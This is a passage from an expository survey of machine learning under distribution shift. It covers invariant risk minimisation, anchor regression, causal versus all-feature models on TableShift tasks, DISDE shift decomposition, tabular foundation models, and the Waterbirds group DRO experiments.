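Σ_d [R_d(Φ) + λ·(slope of R_d(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

If multiplying all the predictions by a constant slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in some domain, the slope of that domain's error at 1 is not zero, and the penalty grows. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

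Colored MNIST was an early test. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the set-up. The label records whether a digit is below 5, but the experimenters flip 25% of the labels at random, so shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label for 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. A model that uses only colour is right for 85% of the training images, so empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises average error on the pooled training data, favours colour over shape. Invariant risk minimisation can detect the problem because the strength of the colour cue differs between the two training domains.

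Two domains are not always enough for the method to single out X1. Suppose the training hospitals have a = 1 and a = 0, and the representation is the full predictor, (X1 + X2)/2. The best constant by which to multiply a prediction f is E[Yf]/E[f²]. The full predictor passes the method's test because this constant is the same in both hospitals, 1.5/1.5 = 1 in the first and 0.5/0.5 = 1 in the second. Its average error across the two is (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1, the same as for X1 alone, so the method does not favor X1. In a third hospital with a = −1, the full predictor's error would be 3.5. Adding training data from a hospital with a = 0.5 would have made it fail the test, because the best multiplier there is about 1.14.

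Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models, but it requires the number of training domains to grow in proportion to the number of parameters in the representation. They report that two domains were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a comparable guarantee for nonlinear models, which include all neural networks of practical interest.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) show that, in the linear case, a predictor that relies on unstable features can satisfy the method's invariance condition if there are too few training domains for the number of such features. In the nonlinear case, they construct a predictor that agrees with the invariant one on nearly all training observations and uses unstable features on the remaining fraction p. Its error rate can vary between training domains by at most p, so the method barely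 penalises it. If most inputs in a new domain fall outside the region where the two predictors agree, the constructed predictor behaves like an ordinary ERM model, and this would be hard to detect during training.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1 can also fail to capture the invariance, even in very simple problems modelled on the examples that motivated the method. It can then do worse than ERM in new domains. These failures occur even with unlimited data, and small samples make them worse.

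Vuong and colleagues offer a broader explanation of why specialised methods do not consistently beat ERM. To generalise, a model must be optimal in all training domains, and its representation must keep the information that predicts the target in every domain. Methods that force data from different domains to look alike may discard some of this information. In the dust example, if one hospital serves miners and another serves office workers, the easiest way to make their patients look alike is to remove dust exposure, the one feature that predicts the target in both.

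### Anchor regression as an intermediate choice

Developers who expect limited shifts can choose something between ERM and a purely causal model. Anchor regression, which Bühlmann and three co-authors developed for linear models, does this with a single setting, γ. In its simplest form, the "anchor" is a label for the domain. Let r be the difference between the target and the prediction, and let r̄_d be its average in domain d. The method minimises

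E[(r − r̄_d)²] + γ·E[r̄_d²]

The first part is the error within domains, and the second part measures how far each domain's average prediction is from its average outcome. When γ = 1, the sum is the usual mean squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises features that make the model predict too high in one domain and too low in another.

For example, suppose coughing reflects disease equally well in every hospital (a = 1), but some hospitals record higher scores for the same cough. Then X2 = Y + n + v, where the shift v is +1 in one training hospital and −1 in another of equal size. Ordinary regression gives the predictor (2/3)X1 + (1/3)X2, whereas anchor regression with γ = 4 gives (5/6)X1 + (1/6)X2.

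| Size of the shift in a new hospital | Error of X1 alone | Error of anchor regression, γ = 4 | Error of ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.17 | 2.33 |

Anchor regression minimises the worst error over shifts up to √γ times as large as those in training, here up to 2. In that range, its error never exceeds 0.83, while both alternatives reach 1. For shifts sufficiently larger than 2, using exposure alone is best. The guarantee covers shifts that add something to a variable, as v does, but not changes in a, such as when a hospital reverses its scale.

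*Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients* (2023) proves a related result for another class of linear models. In these models, the worst error over all shifts up to a limit γ equals a weighted sum of ordinary error functions, so finding it doesn't require searching the possible domains one by one. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, study a similar method and show that its solution approaches the causal model as γ goes to infinity. This result requires that the training domains differ in enough ways to involve every feature and that the differences do not act directly on the target.

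A developer cannot determine which γ to use from these results. Data from the training hospitals show that scores can shift by 1, but predicting whether the next hospital's scores will shift by 2 or by 20 requires knowing how hospitals record coughs.

### When a few labelled cases from the new domain help

Developers can often obtain a few cases with known outcomes from the new domain. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask whether causal knowledge is still useful in that case. They assume the developer has plenty of data from the old domain and a list of feature sets that might be invariant. The developer trains one linear model on each set using the old data, then uses the new cases to decide which model to trust.

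Their procedure divides the new cases into two halves. On the first half, it fits a fresh model and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. If no candidate is left, it returns the fresh model, which limits the harm from a bad list of candidates. On the second half, it combines the remaining candidates into a weighted average, discards those whose predictions differ too much from the average, and repeats both steps until there are none left to discard.

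The result depends on the margin Δ, the difference between the best candidate's error in the new domain and that of its rivals. With M candidates and n labelled cases from the new domain, causal knowledge brings a reliable gain if

Δ is larger than about log(M)/n

Four features give 16 possible feature sets. For 32 labelled cases, the number Zeng and colleagues used when adapting models to new US states, the threshold is about log(16)/32 = 0.09, ignoring constant factors. For 100 cases it is about 0.03. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases has a much weaker guarantee, based on the square root of the same ratio, which is about 0.29 for 32 cases and 0.17 for 100.

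The guarantee also requires that the best candidate has a low error and that n is at least roughly proportional to the number of features. But once n is enough to distinguish the candidates, the developer does not need more cases to reach a lower error. A model trained only on the new cases would need about ten times as many of them to cut its excess error tenfold.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that no procedure can avoid the need for a margin. They consider two candidates and unlimited data from the old domain. If n is smaller than a constant divided by Δ, any procedure that must pick one of the two has a substantial chance of picking the worse one in some domains. A procedure that may combine the candidates or ignore them still risks an excess error of at least Δ/8. Small samples from the new domain look almost the same whichever candidate is better, so they cannot reliably identify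 the better one. This lower bound matches the guarantee for two candidates, but whether longer lists require the factor log(M) remains open. If a developer cannot tell two candidates apart, choosing the worse one does little harm, since their errors differ only by Δ.

Large shifts make the choice easier. Kostin and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of skin cancer that has two causes, X1 and X2, and two symptoms, X3 and X4. In the new population, the causes and the symptom X3 all shift by an amount t, while the mechanism behind X4 stays the same. Models trained on the old population then have these errors in the new one:

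- causes only: 1
- causes and the stable symptom X4: 1/2
- all four features: 1/3 + t²/9

The model that uses all four features is best when the shift t is below about 1.22. At t = 3, its error is 1.33, which is 0.83 higher than the best invariant model's. At t = 6, the gap is 3.83. Because the gap grows with the square of the shift, fewer labelled cases are needed to reject the unstable model when the shift is larger. In simulations with medium shifts, four labelled cases were too few to eliminate the bad candidates, and eight worked much better. At large shifts, four were enough even when the candidates included every possible feature set.

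Methods that rely only on old data do badly in this example. Suppose the developer has two training populations that differ only in X1. The method of Peters and colleagues selects X1 alone, and the resulting model's error grows without limit as t increases. Invariant risk minimisation gives the same model as ordinary training on all four features, since nothing in the training data indicates that X3 can shift.

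Real data can be harder still. Kostin and colleagues found that no set of genes passed the invariance test in measurements of gene activity in human cells, and they attribute this to many unobserved variables. With no causal knowledge to narrow the search, they had to start from all 512 possible feature sets.

### Why no method covers every possible shift

If the new domain may differ from the old one in any way at all, no method can promise to do better than a constant guess. Suppose a model sees only dust exposure X1, and in the new domain severity is either Y = X1 + e or Y = −X1 + e. The training data are compatible with both. For any prediction f based on X1, the average of its errors in the two possible domains is

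1 + E[X1²] + E[f²] = 2 + E[f²]

This is at least 2, so in one of the two domains the error is 2 or more. Ignoring exposure and always predicting 0 gives an error of exactly 2 in both.

Jalaldoust and colleagues propose an approach called partial transportability, which gives a more limited guarantee. The developer states which mechanisms may differ in the new domain and which stay the same. An algorithm then considers every causal model that is consistent with both the training data and these statements, and finds the highest error the classifier could have in any of them. This gives the developer an upper bound on the error instead of a single estimate. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the bound is tight when the variables have a finite number of values, meaning that no smaller upper bound would be valid under the same assumptions.

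The symptom that occurs in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people illustrates such a bound. If a clinic classifies everyone with the symptom as sick and everyone else as healthy, it misclassifies 10% of both groups, so its overall error is 10% whatever share of its patients are sick. The bound is therefore 10% if only that share may change. If the symptom occurred in 20% of healthy people, the error would vary with that share but could never exceed 20%. If the frequency of the symptom among sick and healthy people may also change, the bound is useless because it rises to 100%.

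Bounds can be much higher than the errors seen in training. In one of Jalaldoust and colleagues' simulated examples, a classifier was wrong in about 11% and 6% of cases in two training domains, while the bound for the new domain was 18%. On Colored MNIST, they allowed the link between colour and label to change and estimated the worst possible error of several trained models:

| Model | Worst-case error |
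|---|---|
| ERM | 95% |
| Training that minimises error in the worst training domain | 90% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 65% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Training on grey images | 25% |

Invariant risk minimisation reduced the reliance on colour but still did worse than random guessing in the worst case. Jalaldoust and colleagues then trained a classifier by repeatedly generating the worst domain compatible with their assumptions and adding its data to the training set. After a few rounds, colour agreed with the label in some of the training data and disagreed in the rest, and the classifier learned to use the shape of the digit. Its worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible when a quarter of the labels are flipped at random.

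Jalaldoust and colleagues note that this comparison is not entirely fair, because only their method received a diagram showing that the link with colour might change. The bound's weakness is that it relies on this diagram. If the diagram wrongly lists a mechanism as stable, the error in the new domain can exceed the bound, and the mistake may not be detectable from the training data.

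## Comparisons of models across real states, hospitals and populations

The guarantees for causal features depend on assumptions that nobody can check from the training domain alone. To see how well relying on those assumptions works in practice, researchers gather data with known outcomes from several real domains, train models in some and test them in the others. Real domains differ in many ways at once, so researchers can rarely tell from such a comparison why a model failed, but it shows what a developer would have gained or lost by following a rule such as "use only causes".

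### Fifteen tasks with known domains

Much of this research uses TableShift, a collection of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) present in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Each task comes with a rule that divides the cases into a training domain and a new domain. For each task, Gardner and colleagues report the shift gap, which is accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domain. These are some of the gaps for well-tuned models that combine many decision trees:

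| Target | What separates the domains | Shift gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil's next answer is correct | School | −34.5 |
| A person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability | −14.5 |
| A college has a low completion rate | Type of college | −11.2 |
| An intensive-care patient dies in hospital | Type of insurance | −6.3 |
| A person has diabetes | Race | −4.5 |
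| A household receives food stamps | Region | −2.4 |
| A worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant performance gap between domains, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often a model performs just as well in a new domain.

None of the 19 training methods compared consistently beat the ordinary tree-based models. Methods designed for robustness somewhat narrowed the gap between accuracy in the training domain and accuracy in the new one, but mostly by lowering accuracy in the training domain. Across all tasks and methods, the two accuracies correlated strongly (0.81), probably in part because some tasks are easier than others in every domain.

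### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt used 14 of these tasks and added two, on poverty and health care use. They sorted each task's features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. A wider "arguably causal" group also included features whose influence on the target is plausible but uncertain, or runs both ways. Some tasks also had anti-causal features, which the target almost certainly influences.

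The diabetes task uses 25 features from a US health survey, with domains defined by race. Only four features passed the strict test: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal group had 17, including obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking. These can contribute to diabetes, but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. Six were anti-causal, including high blood pressure, heart disease and current health insurance. People with diabetes have a strong reason to get insurance because treatment is expensive.

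For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained a wide range of models, trying 50 settings per method. They chose settings by accuracy on held-out cases from the training domain, because a developer with no data from the new domain would have to do the same. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

On all 16 tasks, models with all features had the best accuracy both inside and outside the training domain, within the margin of error. Models with arguably causal features likewise did at least as well as those with only strictly causal features on every task. Causal features also did not make accuracy more stable across domains. On seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less for models with all features than for models with causal features. Models with causal features had a smaller drop on only one task, hospital mortality, where they just gave the most common answer.

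The size of the advantage varied greatly between tasks. On the diabetes task, the results charted by Nastl and Hardt range from roughly 87% to 88% in the training domain and from roughly 82% to 84% in the new one, so the choice of features mattered less than the change of population. On the income task, where only 4 of 23 features passed the strict test, the charted results range from about 70% to 80% in the training domain and from about 60% to 80% in the new one.

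On seven tasks, models with causal features did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone. Their weakness was therefore a lack of information rather than instability. High accuracy can hide this weakness when one answer is much more common than the other, but Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusions with balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight.

More surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks that had them. Models using only anti-causal features did no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. This may be because a symptom that doesn't change the prediction by itself can change it when combined with causal features. If high blood pressure raises the chance of diabetes from 12% to 25%, "no diabetes" is still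 the best guess. In someone who is also obese and inactive, the same symptom might raise the chance from 40% to 60% and change the prediction.

### Three objections to the result

Because the experts may have sorted the features wrongly, Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models on different subsets of the features. They removed each causal feature in turn, added each remaining feature in turn to the arguably causal group, and drew 500 random subsets for each task. With one exception, no subset significantly outperformed the full set of features.

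The exception was the task of predicting pupils' answers. Some subsets of the features did better in new schools, and those that did all lacked the feature that records which skill a question tests, such as rounding. The skill clearly influences whether a pupil answers correctly, so this case doesn't support using only causes as features. Perhaps a skill that is hard for pupils in one school is easy in another, but Nastl and Hardt leave the explanation open.

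Missing causes are a more serious problem. The theorem in favour of causal features requires the data to include every direct cause of the target, and none of these checks can restore a cause that nobody recorded. Sex, education, marital status and former smoking are not all the causes of diabetes. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theorem, but they say the burden of proof is now on supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where the methods succeed.

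The shifts may also have been too mild for causal features to have an advantage. In the dust example of the previous section, the predictor that included coughing did worse than the causal one only after a large change in how coughing reflected disease. In 11 of the 14 TableShift tasks, the gap in performance between domains is less than seven points, though a small gap may mean either that the shift was mild or that the model was robust. Models using all features also did better than those using only causal features on the three tasks with gaps of more than ten points, which is evidence against this explanation, but three tasks are too few to settle the question.

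Methods that search for causes automatically did not help either. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant risk minimisation and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and none of these methods improved on ordinary training with the arguably causal features on any task. They also applied the invariance test of Peters and colleagues to six tasks, and it found causes in only one. Another algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

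Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason why using all the features works. If two domains contain the same kinds of cases and differ only by covariate shift, the best prediction for each case is the same in both. A model close to the best predictor in the training domain will then do well in the new one, without a search for stable features.

### Hidden confounders and their proxies

Reddy and colleagues explain the same results in the opposite way. They argue that the relation between features and target does change across domains, because the domains differ in hidden confounders. In their view, non-causal features help because they carry information about those confounders.

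In an invented example, each extra unit of a drug raises a patient's recovery score by 1, and each unit of severity lowers it by 2. Doctors give sicker patients higher doses, but the records omit severity. At clinic A, where severity is 0, patients receive doses of 1, 2 and 3 and score 21, 22 and 23. At clinic B, where severity is 4, they receive 5, 6 and 7 and score 17, 18 and 19. The score rises with the dose at each clinic, but a straight line fitted to all six patients falls by about 0.71 per unit of dose. This reversal is Simpson's paradox, which also appears in the simulation by Reddy and colleagues.

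At a new clinic, severity is 8 and patients receive doses of 9, 10 and 11. Three models trained on clinics A and B would predict these scores:

| Dose | Actual score | Line fitted to the pooled data | True effect of the dose, with an average starting level | Dose and the clinic's average dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 13 | 16.4 | 25 | 13 |
| 10 | 14 | 15.7 | 26 | 14 |
| 11 | 15 | 15 | 27 | 15 |

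The pooled line gets the drug's effect backwards, so a doctor who used it to choose doses would harm patients. But it predicts much better than the model with the correct effect, which is off by 12 points for every patient. The dose helps patients recover but is also a sign of how sick they are, and the pooled line uses it as a sign of sickness. The model in the last column does best because a clinic's average dose shows how sick its patients are, so the model can separate the dose's two roles.

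Like ordinary regression, invariant risk minimisation and two other methods designed for new domains learned the wrong slope in that simulation. Adding summary statistics of the feature in each domain, such as its mean and spread, recovered the correct direction. Adding another variable that the hidden confounder influences improved the predictions further, although a model given the confounder itself did best.

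They also give a general formula for cases where a hidden confounder influences both the features and the target. It equates the information a prediction carries about the target with the information the features carry about it within each domain, minus whatever the prediction leaves unused. The formula implies that developers should preserve differences between domains instead of removing them, but it cannot hold in general. Suppose severity lowered the score by exactly as much as the extra dose raised it, and the clinics' doses overlapped. The dose would predict the score perfectly within each clinic, but the same dose would go with different scores at different clinics, so no single rule based on the dose alone could use all the information available within each clinic. The advice is sensible for cases like the simulation, but the formula does not establish it for every hidden confounder.

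To find out whether real domains differ in this way, Reddy and colleagues measured several kinds of shift in eight TableShift datasets. They used mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They measured covariate shift as the mutual information between the features and the domain, and concept shift as the mutual information between the domain and the target once the features are known. All the measures were significantly above zero in every dataset. Covariate shift ranged from about 0.02 to 0.31, while concept shift was between 1.88 and 2.13 in seven of the eight datasets.

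These concept-shift estimates must be too high, because a yes-or-no target contains at most one bit of information, so the domain cannot provide two bits about it. An estimate with an upward bias could be significantly above zero even without concept shift. Even correct values would not identify a hidden confounder, since a change in eligibility rules can also produce concept shift.

The accuracy results are more useful. Reddy and colleagues trained five methods on each group of features, using a few random settings instead of careful tuning. Average accuracy in the new domains was:

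| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a tree-based method | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO, which minimises error in the worst training domain | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREX, which penalises differences in error between domains | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

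Every method did worst with only the strictly causal features, which agrees with Nastl and Hardt. But three of the five methods did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all features. Most of the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features to the strictly causal ones, and adding the rest helped only some methods.

Using every available feature also carries a risk. *TabFSBench* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that when features shift, a model's performance falls in proportion to the importance of those features. A developer who expects a feature to change therefore has a reason to leave it out, even if it helps on average.

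### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Researchers can test the two explanations against each other by working out how much of a drop in accuracy comes from covariate shift and how much from concept shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for this called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition).

Suppose state A trains a model to predict who is employed, and state B adopts it. The model's only feature is whether a person is under 25.

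| | Under 25 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in state A | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cases in state B | 20% | 80% |
| Model's error rate in state A | 10% | 20% |
| Model's error rate in state B | 15% | 30% |

The model's overall error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12% in state A and 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 30% = 27% in state B. To explain the difference of 15 points, Cai and colleagues compare the states on a shared mix of cases. If a and b are the shares of some type of case in the two states, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to

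a·b / (a + b)

This weight is large only for cases that are common in both states. Here it is 0.16 for each age group, so the shared mix is half under 25 and half older. The method then moves from state A to state B in three steps:

- Change state A's mix to the shared mix, keeping state A's error rates. The error rises from 12% to 15%, so 3 points come from covariate shift.
- Keep the shared mix and switch to state B's error rates. The error rises from 15% to 22.5%, so 7.5 points come from concept shift.
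- Change the shared mix to state B's mix. The error rises from 22.5% to 27%, so another 4.5 points come from covariate shift.

Half of the loss is therefore due to concept shift. With dozens of features, hardly any two people are alike, so nobody can fill in such a table. Cai and colleagues instead train a second model to estimate the probability that a person comes from each state, as if the data contained equal numbers from both. They weight each person from state A by the probability of coming from state B, and vice versa. An under-25 from state A would get a weight of 0.2 and an older person from state A 0.8, which produces the same even mix. People whose features make their state obvious get little weight, because the other state has few people like them to compare with.

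Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on census data where they knew what caused the drop in accuracy. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without data on education, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and DISDE attributed much of the loss to concept shift. When they added education to the West Virginia data and trained a new model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

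The researchers also created a covariate shift by training only on people aged 25 or under. The model was 66% accurate on the general population, and DISDE attributed the drop in accuracy mainly to kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In a milder version, where young people were only overrepresented in the training data, giving older people more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without any new data. These tests show that the method can point to a useful remedy, though the researchers had created the problem themselves in each case.

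Cai and colleagues used DISDE to find out why a popular domain adaptation method had failed on satellite images. The method learns features whose distribution looks the same in both domains. It reduced the loss from covariate shift, but the relation between the new features and the target differed more between the domains, and overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary training.

A model can lose a lot of accuracy to concept shift even when no better model exists for the new domain. Suppose 90% of a group are employed in state A and 70% in state B. A model that predicts "employed" for the whole group loses 20 points of accuracy when it is moved from A to B, all of it through concept shift, yet "employed" is still the best guess in state B. To find out whether the model should change, a researcher has to compare it with one trained in the new domain.

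### How common concept shift is in tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied DISDE to census records and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, an earlier version of the paper by Wang and colleagues that compared California with Puerto Rico. Concept shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87% of the 169 pairs of domains where accuracy fell by more than eight points, but the paper's introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs where concept shift was the main cause.

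| Task and change of domain | Drop in accuracy, in points | Share due to concept shift | Fit between accuracy in old and new domain (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
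| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the age shift in the last row because they had found hardly any natural shifts in which the mix of cases was the main problem. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy in the old domain predicted its accuracy in the new one, with 1 meaning a perfect straight-line relation. The fit was good in the two cases with little concept shift and much weaker elsewhere. For traffic accidents, knowing which model did best in California was almost no help in choosing one for Oregon.

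The 87% figure applies only to pairs with a large drop. It does not mean that concept shift dominates whenever a model moves to a new place, since little may change in many other pairs. Zeng and colleagues later examined every ordered pair of 51 US states and territories on three census tasks, 7,650 pairs in all, and also concluded that differences between places are mainly concept shift.

This appears to conflict with the TableShift results, in which Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the shift gap and concept shift. Instead, the gap was larger where the overall frequency of the target had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. But such a change often brings concept shift with it, as in the example of the specialist clinic and the general practice, so the correlation doesn't rule out concept shift.

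The two collections also define domains differently. Liu and colleagues mostly compare places, whereas many TableShift tasks compare groups of people, such as those with different levels of education. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that this difference matters. In five widely used datasets, they trained models on the largest demographic group, tested them on the smallest, and calculated by what percentage their error exceeded that of the best model for the smallest group. If the model trained on the largest group is wrong for 27% of people and the best model is wrong for 25%, the excess is 27/25 − 1 = 8%. The excess was small in all five datasets, so the relation that the models learned from one group largely held for the other. The excess was considerably larger for most of the changes of place and time in the table above.

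This may also reconcile the findings of Nastl and Hardt with those of Reddy and colleagues. Several of Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks separate domains by race, education or disability, and there the best prediction for each case may be much the same in both domains, as they suggest. Hidden confounders are more likely to matter between states with different economies and laws. This explanation is a guess, because neither team compared causal and non-causal features separately for the two kinds of domain.

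### Named features and a few labelled cases

If concept shift between states comes from missing variables, general knowledge about those states might supply some of what the records lack. Zeng and colleagues tried to draw on such knowledge using a language model. They wrote each census record as text, in sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]", and had the model convert the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. They trained a small neural network on 20,000 embeddings from one state and tested it in another. Unlike the column of occupation codes given to an ordinary model, an embedding can reflect what the word "occupation" and the names of the jobs mean.

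The three tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a young adult still lives at last year's address, and whether someone on a low income has public health insurance. Zeng and colleagues measured performance with the macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" classes even if one is rare. Among the pairs of states where the best method led by at least one point, embeddings won in 85% for income and 78% for addresses, but only 45% for public insurance.

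In the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shift, embeddings improved the neural network's score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 points for addresses, but worsened it for public insurance. This may be because eligibility for much public insurance depends on state rules, which a description of an individual may not include, though Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They then continued training the network on 32 labelled cases from the new state. On the public-insurance task, the gain was 1.2 points on average but reached 5.8 points in the 100 pairs with the strongest concept shift. The theory of Kostin and colleagues would lead us to expect gains that grow with the shift.

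In the worst 500 pairs, the adapted network beat XGBoost by 2.2 points. This comparison slightly favours the network, because both methods used 32 labelled cases from the new state to choose their settings, but only the network received another 32 for training. To separate the effect of having more cases from the effect of training on them, Zeng and colleagues also gave an unadapted network all 64 for choosing settings. Training on half of them instead was clearly better for addresses and public insurance but made little difference for income.

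To describe the new state to the model, Zeng and colleagues added embeddings of Wikipedia's account of each state's economy, with mixed results. For public insurance, with adaptation, the score rose by a further 1.4 points on average, but for addresses it fell. It is also unclear whether the embeddings help because of the meaning of the feature names. Testing that would require changing the names while leaving the values alone.

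### Foundation models for tables

Tabular foundation models are a newer approach, in which one large model is trained in advance on many different tables. Given some labelled cases from a new table, the model predicts the rest without the usual training. TabPFN is the best-known example. Zeng and colleagues tested an early version, giving it 1,024 labelled cases from the old state. Their adapted embeddings did significantly better, although TabPFN had neither the full 20,000 cases from the old state nor the training cases from the new one.

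Later models still have this problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests TabPFN, TabICL, Mitra, TabFM and LimiX on three TableShift tasks: repayment of home loans, voting, and lead in children's blood. Every model performed worse in the new domain, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the type of shift. As with older models, those that did better in the training domain tended to do better in the new one. The comparison does not separate concept shift from covariate shift, so we cannot tell from it whether training on many tables protects against a change of meaning. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) is better suited to that question because it applies DISDE to a later version of TabPFN on nine datasets with shifts.

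Differences between subgroups within a state can affect a model's score more than moving the model to another state. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests TabPFN within Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, and when moved from one of these states to another. Its average score was 79.6 within states and 78.2 across them. Within states, its score for the worst subgroup was 66.8, almost 13 points below the average. The most successful adaptation in the paper raised the worst-subgroup score to 77.2 within states and from 64.2 to 76.9 across them, and the average score rose slightly in both cases.

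## Training experiments in which two features are deliberately tied together

Researchers can find out which feature misled a model by building the training data themselves. Comparisons between real states or hospitals rarely reveal this. The researchers make two features agree in nearly all the training examples, so a model can learn either one and still be right almost every time. They then separate the two features in the test data. A model that learned the wrong one makes its errors on the examples where the features disagree.

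### The Waterbirds dataset

The standard dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in a forest:

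| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbirds** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbirds** | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, half of each kind of bird appears on each background.

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water is right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It is wrong for all 240 images in the two small groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy alongside average accuracy. For this rule, the two figures are 0% and 95%. (The average on the test set also comes to 95%, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set.)

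Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, with standard empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

A low score in a small group could have other causes. Perhaps 56 images are too few to learn from, or some birds are simply hard to recognise. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, checked this by varying how often bird and background agreed in training. They also tested each model on birds against plain grey:

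| Training images | Worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy on grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The first three rows are good evidence that the correlation causes the errors. The model in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not learn the correlation from these images, but its worst-group score was about as low as that of the model trained on the 95% set. Unfamiliar backgrounds may have caused its errors, or it may have learned the correlation from ImageNet, on which all these networks were first trained. A worst-group score of about 75% is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model learned the correlation from Waterbirds.

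In Waterbirds, the background changes meaning between training and test. In the training set, 85% of images with water show a waterbird, whereas in the test set waterbirds are no more common on water than on land. If we treat the whole image as the feature, its meaning stays the same, because the bird is always visible and determines the label, so training and test differ only by covariate shift.

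### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues proposed to train for the worst group directly. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), requires a group label for every training image. If R_g(θ) is the average loss of a model with parameters θ in group g, the method solves

minimise over θ: max_g R_g(θ)

In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats these steps:

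1. Draw a training image and calculate the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply the weight of that image's group by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on that image, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose four groups start with weights of 25% each, and the loss is 1.1 in one group and 0.1 in the others. With η = 1, one update for each group raises the high-loss group's weight to about 48%. The model then learns more from that group than from any other until another group has the highest loss.

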